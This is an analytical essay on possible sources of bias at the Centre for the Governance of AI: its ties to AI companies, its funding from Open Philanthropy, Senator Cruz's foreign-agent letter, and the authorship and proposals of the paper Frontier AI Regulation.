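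*Frontier AI Regulation* is a less clear case. Anyone can read and criticise the paper, but its authors included Miles Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI. Company co-authors may have supplied facts or only made the paper harder for the industry to dismiss, and a citation in testimony can't show which. Other work needed no access. GovAI's 2025 study of how companies assess risk relative to their competitors raised concerns about policies that let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival's release. Companies publish their safety frameworks, so a careful reader with no contacts could have raised the same concerns.

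### Would anyone have asked GovAI without the ties?

Governments probably would have sought GovAI's advice even without its ties to companies. Garfinkel attributes GovAI's position to its early bet on the importance of AI, when few others were working on it. When governments suddenly wanted advice in 2023, GovAI had years of research to offer and there were few experts to choose from. It also had good connections in government, which may explain its British work better than its connections to companies do. Anderljung, for example, had earlier been seconded to the UK Cabinet Office.

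It is less clear that companies would have consulted GovAI without its ties to them. A company's leaders wanted Dafoe's advice before they employed him, so expertise may have led to the tie rather than the other way round. After the Seoul summit, companies also had a practical reason to seek knowledgeable readers for their safety frameworks. But showing someone an unfinished framework takes trust, and a company is more likely to trust an institute whose founder or former staff it knows. Without the ties, companies would probably still have read GovAI's papers but shown it fewer drafts. It would help to compare GovAI with institutes that have similar expertise and fewer company ties. If companies consult those institutes just as often, GovAI's ties add little to its access.

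Even if the ties help the research, that justifies some of them much better than others. It is a good reason for GovAI to talk to companies, interview their staff and read their drafts, a weaker reason for company employees to be GovAI affiliates, and hardly a reason for one of them to help lead the institute. Dafoe was advising Hassabis and Legg before DeepMind paid him a salary, so he had at least some access before he took the job.

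## The case that company ties bias the research

A reader using the name ofer posted one of the clearest objections to GovAI's company ties under its 2021 announcement, when Allan Dafoe was going to co-lead GovAI while working at DeepMind. Ofer pointed to the effect of regulation on Alphabet's share price and saw a severe conflict of interest in anything GovAI "does (or avoids doing)" about regulation. Ofer also quoted questions from GovAI's research agenda about what legal tools a state could use to control AI companies and how the companies would regard a government's involvement. While employed by DeepMind, Dafoe would help decide how much work GovAI did on those questions.

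GovAI replied that it would keep studying regulation. It described most of its policy work so far as foundational and said the work had "seldom passed judgment on whether there should be more or less regulation". It had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, but said it would probably adopt measures such as recusal for people with a clear conflict. Markus Anderljung, who later ran GovAI's policy work, almost certainly wrote the reply. After the relaunch, he posted a follow-up to ofer in the same thread, linking to the conflict-of-interest principles GovAI had since written.

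Ofer later withdrew part of the argument, the claim that Alphabet is legally obliged to maximise its stock price. Ofer crossed out "legally" after 90 minutes and retracted the whole claim in January 2022 as probably "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong". Ofer said the objection doesn't depend on that claim. A senior employee can have reasons to care about the share price whatever the company's duties are. Ofer also found Alphabet guidelines that require senior vice presidents to own at least $6 million of its shares, to align their interests with those of stockholders. Dafoe didn't hold that rank, but the rule shows that Alphabet expects share ownership to affect people's decisions.

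GovAI's answer was weaker than it may have looked, because seldom judging the matter isn't clearly neutral. A company that faces few rules has no reason to mind an institute that rarely asks for more. The answer also became outdated after the relaunch, when GovAI set up a policy team to work out what governments and AI labs should do, which is hard without passing judgement.

Anderljung's comments from around that time illustrate his judgements. The EU was deciding how far its AI Act should cover the makers of general-purpose AI, as well as the businesses that put such systems to risky uses. Anderljung thought that requirements on every general system would be "hugely onerous" and probably a bad idea, a view that companies would have welcomed. But he also wanted developers to look for high-risk uses of their models and report unregistered ones to the authorities. And he liked the idea that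 businesses could build high-risk products only on models that had passed a conformity assessment, perhaps a lighter one. Companies would have liked that much less. His comments could be quoted selectively to support a suspicion of bias or to counter it.

### How a tie could bias research

Ties to companies could bias an institute's work in at least five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

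Bias could begin with the choice of topics. In the interview *Markus Anderljung on the AI Policy Landscape*, Anderljung said that people who want to affect AI labs often have to find a problem the companies already have or "will start feeling soon". This is sensible advice for persuading companies, but a whole research agenda based on it would leave out problems that companies cause for other people and never feel themselves. If that happened at an institute, its papers would cover testing, security and compliance much more often than liability for harm, and institutes without company contacts would have a different mix of topics.

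A researcher with access to a company's unpublished work may lose that access if she criticises the company publicly. Suppose she has read two drafts of its safety framework in confidence and hopes to see the next one. The published version omits a safeguard that was in the second draft. If she says so publicly, she breaks a confidence and probably won't see another draft. If she complains privately, the company might restore the safeguard. Staying silent in public could be both right and convenient, and she may not know which reason moved her. If researchers censor themselves in this way, those with access will criticise a framework more gently than equally expert people without it, and will become blunter once their access ends.

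Some people in AI safety do criticise the companies openly. Examples given in an exchange under Akash's forum post include the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Jan Leike, a former OpenAI researcher. The person behind AI Lab Watch, which evaluates AI companies, added that senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about the project, but admitted there was a selection effect in the feedback they heard. GovAI isn't among the examples, but the list is short and informal. The exchange suggests that criticising the companies loses a researcher less goodwill among safety people than one might fear, but it doesn't show how much goodwill the researcher loses at the companies.

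The hope of a later job at an AI company can influence even researchers who have no access to lose. The effect should be strongest among fellows and one-year scholars, who will soon need work, and weak in a professor with tenure. It should also depend on where people want to work. GovAI lists the US Senate among the places its 2025 alumni went, and a fellow who hopes to work there has little reason to soften criticism of Google. If the hope of a company job does bias research, people who later join a company should write less critical papers than colleagues who later join a government.

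Shared assumptions can bias research even when neither ambition nor fear is involved. People who attend the same events and read the same papers come to assume the same things, for example that companies will build more powerful models whatever happens and that the useful question is how. This bias would continue after the tie ended, because researchers aren't holding anything back. The evidence would be the options missing from a paper. This is also the hardest kind of bias to blame on companies, since a researcher may have held the assumption before she met anyone who worked at one, and the assumption may be correct.

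A company can also borrow an institute's credibility without changing its research. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for experts, and that the dominant technology companies supplying the expertise have their own interests. A charity's apparent approval is therefore valuable to these companies. A company could tell a minister that outside experts had reviewed its safety framework without mentioning that they had found it vague. Evidence of this would be in companies' speeches and lobbying papers, so a search of GovAI's publications would miss it. GovAI usually doesn't name the companies it advises, which limits the credit they can take in public but also makes it awkward for GovAI to correct a company that exaggerates.

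### The comparison with tobacco

In the same thread, ofer recommended an interview with Mohamed Abdalla, co-author of *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). The paper compares the academic ties of 14 technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, with those of the tobacco industry.

Tobacco companies set up a research council in the 1950s that gave hundreds of millions of dollars to independent scientists. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to subjects unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals acknowledging that nicotine is addictive but funded work on whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer. So the money could distort what the public learned about smoking even if every scientist who took it was honest.

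Abdalla and Abdalla checked how many of the research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ties to technology companies. They counted direct funding, such as grants and awards, and then any financial tie, including past jobs and company money for graduate study.

| Professors with known funding | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
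| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one recent paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages exclude the more than 40% of professors whose websites gave too little information. The true shares are probably lower, because one internship on a CV was enough to count as a tie, while ruling out ties required a fairly complete CV. If none of the 16 ethics authors with unknown funding had a tie, the 97% figure would fall to 65%, which is still a majority.

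The figures also show little evidence that companies single out professors who write about ethics, since those professors were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general. A simple explanation is that companies fund AI research, and computer scientists who write about AI ethics mostly do AI research too. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI group because they saw this possible confounder.

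They also looked at 17 commentary articles on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*. Ten had at least one author who had been financially involved with one of the companies at some point.

The study didn't compare what professors with ties wrote with what the others wrote, so it doesn't measure bias. Abdalla and Abdalla claim that money and repeated contact can influence people who mean well, but they say they cannot prove that technology companies intended to influence academia. Researchers know what tobacco companies intended because litigation brought out their internal documents, and nothing similar had happened to the technology companies. Mohamed Abdalla once interned at Google, which counts as a tie by the study's own measure, and he still wrote the paper.

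The study is about universities, and only part of it applies to GovAI. It is mainly about research money, and GovAI refuses donations from companies. Its points about past employment and long contact do apply. So does the example of the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others founded in 2016 to study good practice. Some participants concluded that its nonprofit members had no power and mainly made it look legitimate. Access Now, a human rights group, resigned because it didn't find that the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes. GovAI comments on companies' safety frameworks, and it could also make companies look legitimate without having any power over them. Its annual reports don't name any change that a company made on its advice, so they can't rule this out.

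Abdalla and Abdalla accept an important part of the argument for access, which is that critical work is close to impossible unless companies open their systems to researchers. In their view, academics who want to do good therefore have to expose themselves to conflicts of interest. They propose a law forcing companies to give unaffiliated academics access. Until such a law exists, they consider disclosure too weak and favour cutting back relationships between companies and the people who study them. GovAI does well by that standard in its funding, but badly in its choice of affiliates.

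### What policy experts reported

Wei, Ezell and colleagues discuss think tanks directly in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of regulatory capture. The study reports on 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The team contacted nobody who was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Kevin Wei, the lead author, showed the interviewees a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI at the time. Setting the agenda came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in nine. The status of industry experts and executives came up in seven, as did influence through the media.

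Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. The majority worried that capture could lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, the "moat digging" that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned of in 2026.

These counts record what experts worried about in January and February 2024, before anyone was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU. The sample wasn't random, and a list of possible mechanisms may have prompted people to mention some they wouldn't have thought of. Three interviewees, speaking about think tanks in general, said they could face the same influences as universities.

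One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said that companies can support people who already agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view". An institute could therefore be completely sincere and still be prominent partly because companies prefer its views. If this is true of GovAI, companies would seek its advice more often than that of equally expert groups that are more critical of them.

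An executive at an American think tank worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, in effect set the agenda for regulation. GovAI advises companies on these policies, and by helping to improve them, it may strengthen the case for leaving companies in charge of their own rules. Wei and colleagues add that this kind of agenda-setting isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial. Better frameworks are also useful while no law exists, and legislators can copy their good parts later.

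At an academic conference on fairness in AI, an AI ethics researcher asked a small circle of people, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. The researcher told this story to show how common company ties are even among critics, but it also complicates the case for bias, because it shows that people with ties can remain critics.

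Wei is now a research scholar at GovAI. GovAI's *Kevin Wei* and the RAND profile list the same Harvard law degree, Georgia Tech master's degree and scholarship at Tsinghua University, and the RAND profile includes the capture study among Wei's work. The study came from RAND and Harvard, although its acknowledgements list Anderljung among the people who contributed conversations and feedback. GovAI took on someone who had warned in print about industry influence on think tanks, which is weak evidence that it doesn't avoid the subject, though a similar study by GovAI itself would be stronger evidence.

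### Critics from opposite directions

Two groups both distrust close ties to AI companies, though they disagree about almost everything else in AI policy. One studies harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. The other wants companies to stop building more powerful systems.

Scholars who study AI's present harms suspect that institutes with company links steer attention towards speculative risks. In a podcast transcribed by Podchaser, the journalist Ezra Klein described the underlying dispute as one between people who think talk of AI killing everyone distracts from what we should really fear and people who think algorithmic bias is a small problem compared with a threat to everybody's life. The ethics researcher in the interview study made the related complaint that a focus on generated text and images lets people ignore police, military and surveillance uses.

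*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies' influence threatens the rule of law. The researchers analysed news articles about large global AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and found techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. They criticise companies and the governments that go along with them, so the criticism would apply to GovAI only if the companies exerted some of their influence through it.

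The complaint about speculative risks fits GovAI only in part. In his comments on the EU's AI Act, Anderljung worried about people using a chatbot as a therapist, which is not a speculative risk. The supposed motive is also doubtful. Three interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of direct rules for general-purpose systems. Concern about catastrophe tends to support direct rules for the developers of those systems, so an institute that stresses catastrophic risk may be arguing for what the companies were trying to avoid.

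The complaint is stronger as a point about officials' limited attention, since time they spend on engineered pathogens can't go to faulty welfare algorithms. But this would be just as true if GovAI had no company ties, so it is better evidence of a disagreement about priorities than of bias.

Campaigners for a pause usually share GovAI's worry about catastrophe but object to its response. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. From this point of view, safety frameworks are a problem because they set conditions for continuing development. An institute that helps a company write a better framework makes the company look responsible, and so lends legitimacy to a race that no company should be in. Even severe comments could have this effect, because the company can say that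 it asked for them. The argument applies to every institute that advises frontier developers, including GovAI.

The best reply comes from Dafoe's view of competition. If rivals force one another to keep going, an institute that refuses to help won't slow them down, and they will continue with worse safety policies. This reply works if an institute's apparent approval has little effect on how the public and governments treat a company. GovAI would have trouble arguing that, though, if it also claimed that its advice greatly influences governments.

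People around GovAI have also taken pausing seriously. Jide Alaga, for example, proposed a scheme for a joint pause, but it would start only after developers had found dangerous capabilities, and many campaigners would say that by then it could be too late.

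## Reliance on Open Philanthropy and its critics

GovAI takes no donations from companies, so most criticism of its finances concerns Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff choose the grants, and *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* identifies Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, as its main funder. Open Philanthropy's published grants to GovAI between 2020 and June 2025 total about $15.8 million.

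| Awarded | Purpose | Amount | Duration or route |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | General support | $450,000 | Through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| December 2021 | Field-building | $2,537,600 | Two years, through the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Undated | Workshop on computing power | $50,532 | |
| Undated | Research assistant | $19,200 | |
| May 2023 | General support | $3,000,000 | Amount updated in 2024 |
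| October 2024 | General support | $2,500,000 | |
| November 2024 | General support | $400,000 | Two years |
| November 2024 | General support | $600,000 | Three years |
| February 2025 | General support (two grants) | $2,995,207 | |
| February 2025 | Field-building | $441,613 | |
| June 2025 | General support | $2,800,000 | |

Open Philanthropy put its 2023 general grant to GovAI at $1.5 million in a March 2024 update, while Good Ventures put it at $3 million in a July 2024 update. These figures almost certainly describe one grant that Open Philanthropy doubled, because it lists only one general grant to GovAI for 2023, at $3 million. The total of $15.8 million excludes a May 2025 grant, which Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) mentions without giving its size, and any grants after June.

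About 80% of the money was unrestricted general support. Most of the rest was for bringing more people into the field of AI governance. The small workshop grant is the clearest case of Open Philanthropy paying for a topic. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop*, an entry on a site that collects grant records, says the grant was for discussing ways that governing computing power could reduce existential risk from AI. Computing power has been one of GovAI's main research subjects. The grant may have encouraged that research, or Open Philanthropy may have funded work GovAI already wanted to do.

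How often a grant comes up for renewal matters as well as its size. Open Philanthropy awarded GovAI at least eight grants between October 2024 and June 2025. Each gave Open Philanthropy a chance to refuse, although a fast-growing institute would also have had reason to ask for money several times. The longer grants protect GovAI better. If its researchers publish something during the first year of a three-year grant that Open Philanthropy dislikes, GovAI has two years to find other money.

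### What GovAI spends and who else pays

GovAI's spending tripled between 2023 and 2025. Open Philanthropy, under its old or new name, is the only donor that GovAI's annual reports name for all three years.

| Year | Spending | Donors named by GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | Open Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV |
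| 2025 | $11.9 million | Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy |

GovAI also had anonymous donors in 2023 and 2024, and small donors.

GovAI can spend a grant after the year in which it was awarded, so dividing a year's grants by that year's spending would not give Open Philanthropy's share of it. Some of the money awarded in November 2024, for example, was for 2027. In 2023, GovAI drew on $4.2 million from a mixture of new donations and earlier commitments.

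GovAI's accounts could in principle show what share of its income comes from Open Philanthropy. GovAI completed its first audit in 2025, covering its 2024 accounts. Its annual report gives total spending and a rough breakdown (about 60% went on staff in 2025), but not how much came from each donor. As an American public charity, GovAI also has to file a tax return that the public can inspect, but the public version doesn't have to name donors. GovAI could resolve the question by stating in its annual report what percentage of its income comes from its largest funder.

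Without that figure, the best evidence is GovAI's report on 2023, published in May 2024. GovAI said there that it had historically relied on a few main funders, and that Open Philanthropy was the largest so far. It also said it was "poised to secure" a new commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its expenses for the next two years, with room for growth.

### The pledge to diversify

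In the same report, GovAI committed to finding a wider range of donors because it thought this would make it more resilient. It expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. This pledge was consistent with accepting more money from Open Philanthropy, since two years of secure funding gave GovAI time to look for other donors.

A year later GovAI repeated the pledge and said it expected to hire a professional fundraiser in 2025. GovAI's report on 2025 doesn't repeat the pledge. The report names 11 new operations staff, including a general counsel and two hiring specialists, but nobody with a fundraising title, though the list may be incomplete. Somebody may be working on fundraising, because GovAI now gives potential donors a dedicated fundraising email address instead of its general one.

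GovAI has found more donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, awarded it $756,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. Only $60,000 of this was an ordinary grant, and the other $696,000 was a matching pledge. Funders normally pay out matching pledges as other people give, so the pledge rewarded GovAI for finding new donors. Small donors gave more than $100,000 in 2023, and people can now donate through two online platforms.

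These sums are small compared with GovAI's needs. It spent about $1 million a month in 2025, so the award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would keep it going for about three weeks. Open Philanthropy's listed grants between October 2024 and June 2025 came to $9.7 million, nearly 13 times as much. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the anonymous donors may have given much more, but the published sums are no evidence that GovAI could manage without its largest funder.

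GovAI's growth may also have made losing Open Philanthropy's support more dangerous, even if the funder's share of spending has fallen. If Open Philanthropy had covered 70% of spending in 2023 and 50% in 2025 (invented percentages applied to GovAI's real budgets), its withdrawal would have left a gap of $2.7 million in 2023 and about $6 million in 2025. GovAI has since planned a new office in Washington, around 100 fellows in 2026 and a research team 25–50% larger, which would add salaries and rent that are hard to cut quickly.

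The newer donors are also similar to the old one. Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both care a lot about catastrophic risks from AI, and Giving What We Can, one of the two donation platforms, comes from the effective altruism movement. Having several such donors helps if one runs out of money or falls out with GovAI's director. It helps much less if GovAI reaches a conclusion the whole movement dislikes, because they might all stop giving.

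### The funders' own ties to AI companies

GovAI's ban on company donations doesn't cover individuals who have invested in AI companies, and several people behind its funding have had close ties to these companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at the company since 2025. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn led that round and had earlier invested in DeepMind.

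The OpenAI grant and the Anthropic investments create different conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy's grant gave it influence over OpenAI but no share of the profits, while investors in Anthropic gain when the company becomes more valuable. Even an investor who plans to give all the gains away would have more money for grants, and its grantees may benefit.

This would affect a GovAI researcher's income only after a long chain of events. She would have to recommend a strict rule, a government would have to adopt it, Anthropic would have to lose value, and her funder would then have to cut GovAI's grant rather than another grantee's. I doubt many researchers think that far ahead.

 

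Personal respect is a more plausible influence. A grantmaker who knows and admires the people at Anthropic may find a proposal more convincing when it resembles what Anthropic already does. Such connections are common because the field is small. Anne le Roux, for example, left GovAI to work for Anthropic's president, who was married to a co-founder of GovAI's largest funder. The move was not improper, but it shows how closely an institute, its funder and a company can be connected.

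If these ties biased GovAI's work, the bias should favour Anthropic in particular. GovAI's papers would treat Anthropic's safety framework as the model for others, or criticise the same weakness more harshly at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Bias from Allan Dafoe's job would instead lead to gentle treatment of Google DeepMind. A paper that criticised all three companies equally harshly would count against both suspicions. Leniency towards all three would need another explanation, such as a general wish to stay on good terms with the industry.

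### One funder for many institutes

A broader criticism is that Open Philanthropy shapes the assumptions of the whole field. It has also given $5.4 million to the University of Oxford for an AI governance initiative, according to its grants database. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records another $11.5 million over two years for a think tank that, like GovAI, works on AI standards, computing power and international governance.

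This could mislead a government that wants several independent opinions. An official might ask all three institutes whether companies should need a licence to train very powerful models, and all three might say yes. If one grantmaker chose the institutes partly because they took the same risks seriously, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. They may still be right, and each may have reached its answer honestly.

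The shared funder also makes bias harder to detect. Comparing GovAI with other institutes can't show what difference Open Philanthropy's funding makes if they all receive it. That would require groups with similar expertise but different funders, such as university departments with public grants, and those groups differ from GovAI in many other ways.

Open Philanthropy's defenders can point out that it funded this work when few others would. Without it, there would probably have been fewer institutes, and companies would have supplied more of the expertise that governments used. This is a good defence of the early grants, but a weaker defence of one funder's dominance now that AI is a major political subject and many more foundations could pay for research on it.

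Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been trying to work with more donors. In its December newsletter, it explained that the new name better reflected its role as a funder and adviser "working with many donors" (Coefficient Giving, 2025). This could make its grantees less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, but they would rely just as much on the judgement of its staff, who would still recommend the grants.

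### The reporting on Open Philanthropy's network

The criticism reached a wider public in 2023. In September, Politico described effective altruists' influence on the British government's plans for AI. In October, it reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer attention towards speculative catastrophes and rules that suited the leading companies.

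Placing staff in government is a more direct form of influence than publishing papers, which legislators can leave unread, because a fellow may draft the questions for a hearing. Still, fellows take instructions from the office where they work, and other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, have paid for fellows in Congress for decades. The Association's fellows, however, work on many subjects and don't come from a programme with one main funder and a strong view about which risks matter.

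Horizon is separate from GovAI, but GovAI has itself lent staff to the British technology department and the OECD, which raises the same concern on a smaller scale. GovAI didn't say in its report on 2025 who paid the secondees' salaries. If GovAI paid them, its donors were in effect subsidising government work, and the departments concerned should say so publicly.

### Senator Cruz's letter

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about European influence on American AI policy. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organisation, to disclose it.

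The committee presented this as a call for an investigation in *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). The requests at the end of the letter were narrower. Cruz wanted the Justice Department to send him three sets of documents by 12 December:

- records of when GovAI registered, if it ever had
- the department's correspondence with GovAI about registration since January 2023
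- its communications with GovAI or other foreign organisations about a departmental programme called Justice AI

The legal argument holds only if GovAI carried out political activities in the United States as the agent of a foreign principal that directed it, controlled it or paid for a major part of its work.

Cruz had a lot of evidence of political activity, which the act defines broadly enough to include most attempts to influence federal policy. GovAI had answered government requests for comment, spoken at a Senate forum and met policymakers in Washington. It was about to co-host a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Cruz took several of these examples from GovAI's annual report, where it had presented them as achievements.

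Cruz had much less evidence that GovAI was anyone's agent. He mentioned its research with the British institute, its British leadership and its mostly foreign directors, but didn't identify a foreign body that gave GovAI orders or most of its money. He never mentioned Open Philanthropy, which is American. GovAI's dependence on Open Philanthropy, which worries its other critics, is therefore some of the best evidence against his accusation.

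Cruz also called GovAI itself a "principal of a foreign agent". The most charitable reading is that he meant the British organisation was the foreign principal and its American branch, which he described as a shell subsidiary with a virtual office, was the agent. Legally, though, the British company is the subsidiary of the American one. Cruz's description was closer to how GovAI operated day to day, since its office was in Oxford and its director lived in Britain.

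The act exempts academic and scientific work, but Cruz argued that the exemption protects only people who do nothing else. This is a more serious point for GovAI, which tells its donors that it exists to help institutions make better decisions. An institute can't easily take credit for influencing policy and also claim to do only scholarship. But losing the exemption would matter only if GovAI were acting for a foreign principal.

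*US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on ‘onerous’ AI* (2024), a Reuters story in Business Day, quotes a GovAI spokesperson who called GovAI "a strictly independent organisation" and promised to cooperate with the authorities if required. Garland left office in January 2025. GovAI's report on that year mentions neither the letter nor any registration. GovAI also expanded its American work that year, running its first fellowship in Washington and taking on two scholars to work on US policy. This suggests that the letter had little legal effect, though it doesn't rule out private correspondence with the department.

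Cruz's letter provides some independent evidence of GovAI's influence, since it comes from a critic. Cruz noted that GovAI was cited several times in draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. He thought GovAI had helped to shape the guidance.

Political pressure can also bias an institute, and GovAI's priorities shifted after the letter and the change of president. GovAI ended its report on 2023 by promising to do everything in its power to ensure the safe development of AI. In the report on 2025, Garfinkel asked how decision-makers could ensure that valuable systems "are developed quickly and adopted widely" and how they could protect the public. GovAI's American work that year covered export promotion and the cost of data centres, and it planned to study US competitiveness.

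The new priorities suited the new administration better. That may be because GovAI feared people like Cruz, because it wanted to be useful to whoever was in power, or because these questions had become more important. GovAI had been planning to do more work in the United States since at least May 2024, so the letter can't explain the expansion itself. But governments, as well as companies and funders, could bias GovAI's work.

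### Control and selection

Open Philanthropy's funding of GovAI does not by itself show that it decides what GovAI concludes, though critics sometimes treat it as if it did. Evidence of control would be a grant that depended on a particular finding, or a draft that GovAI changed or a project it dropped because a funder objected. The published grant descriptions contain nothing like this, but they are only a few sentences long, and the grant agreements and emails would be much better evidence. Open Philanthropy could also make its views known less formally, since one of its staff sat on GovAI's advisory board until 2024.

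GovAI's researchers could also adjust their work, without being asked, to fit what they guess the funder wants. Comparing papers from just before a grant renewal with papers from other times could test this. The comparison wouldn't work well for late 2024 and early 2025, when grants came so often that almost every paper appeared shortly before one.

A funder can affect which views officials hear through its choice of grantees, without interfering in anyone's research. For example, two small groups might apply for money in the same year. One thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants to study how companies can prevent that. The other thinks the danger is exaggerated and wants to study why officials believe in it. Open Philanthropy files its grants to GovAI under "potential risks from advanced AI", and a funder with that focus will probably choose the first group. Five years later,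 that group might have 40 staff and an office in central London, while the other still has two professors and a part-time assistant, so officials would hear much more from the first.

There is good evidence that selection of this kind happens, since Open Philanthropy states its priorities publicly. This is not a scandal. Most people would expect a foundation that wants cleaner rivers to fund people who think dirty rivers are a problem.

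Rules about who can see drafts and who votes on which decisions can limit a funder's control, but they don't address selection. For that, the field needs funders who disagree with one another. GovAI can't create them by itself, but it can ask people outside its circle to check its work. Luca Righetti did something similar when he had six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) review his estimate of the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic. Their median estimates were similar to his, though everyone was very uncertain. GovAI could ask outsiders to review the assumptions it shares with its funders, and pay some of them to argue that the risks are small.

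## What GovAI's papers recommend and who co-wrote them

If company ties soften GovAI's research, the papers it writes with company employees should recommend weaker requirements for companies than its other papers do. An obvious first comparison is between the 2023 papers that GovAI considers influential and that critics attacked by name, and papers from 2024 and 2025 about checking companies' safety frameworks, which appear to be among the most demanding GovAI has published. All of these papers stand out for what they recommend or for the arguments they caused, so they are a poor guide to GovAI's average output but a reasonable place to look for large differences.

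### Who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public from the most capable AI models and that governments would have to intervene. More of its 24 authors worked for AI companies than for GovAI.

| Employer or client | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5, including one contractor |
| Google DeepMind | 2 |
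| Microsoft | 1 |
| Cohere For AI, the research arm of an AI company | 1 |
| GovAI | 4 |
| Universities, think tanks and other nonprofits | 9 |
| Akin Gump, a law firm | 2 |

Between seven and nine authors worked for AI companies, depending on how one counts Gillian Hadfield and Yonadav Shavit. Hadfield lists OpenAI last of four affiliations, after three in Toronto, so a count of first-listed employers would miss her. Shavit lists Harvard, with a note that he did the work as a contractor for OpenAI.

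A note in the paper credits three people with setting its direction as well as writing and research: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. OpenAI's staff therefore had a larger part in the paper than their share of the author list suggests. No one from Anthropic is an author, but the acknowledgements thank its co-founder Jack Clark, along with Allan Dafoe and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky.

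All of this is in the opening pages, which is good disclosure by the standards of policy research. Those pages also include a note that an author need not agree with every claim and doesn't speak for an employer. They contain no information about whether any author owned shares in an AI company or whether a company reviewed the text before publication.

### What the paper would require of companies

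Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They think such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people misusing a model after its release, and models spread quickly through copying, theft or open release. In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

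Under the proposal, governments would support a process for writing safety standards, collect information about what developers are building, and ensure that developers comply with the standards. The compliance measures range from voluntary certification to a regulator that could inspect sites, demand audits, name offenders publicly and impose fines. The strictest measure is a licence, which a company would need before releasing a frontier model widely and perhaps before training one. Similar rules already apply to drugs, which need approval before they can be sold, and to experimental aircraft, which in the United States need a special certificate even for testing.

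The suggested standards would require a developer to test its model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results and keep checking the model after release. A chatbot that can answer school biology questions would need no extra restrictions. The developer should not release an assistant that could design a pathogen capable of causing a Covid-scale pandemic and order its manufacture, and should consider deleting it. Under these rules, a company could spend $100 million on a model and never earn anything from it.

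In 2023, though, the rules would have burdened companies much less. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no existing model had clearly dangerous capabilities and that requiring licences for existing models could be too onerous. They would require licences only for the highest-risk activities, and only once there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other measures looked inadequate. Until then, they wanted developers to work with academics and civil society to try out safety practices that could later become official standards. That would let companies help draft their own rules from an early stage, which a critic could fairly object to more than the licences.

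People in the industry already accepted some of the standards, too. Anderljung and colleagues cite GovAI's 2023 survey of 51 experts, some of them company staff, in which 98% agreed that leading developers should assess risks before releasing a model. The same share supported outside audits and having outsiders try to make models misbehave. A rule with that much support may be a good one, but companies are unlikely to find it very burdensome.

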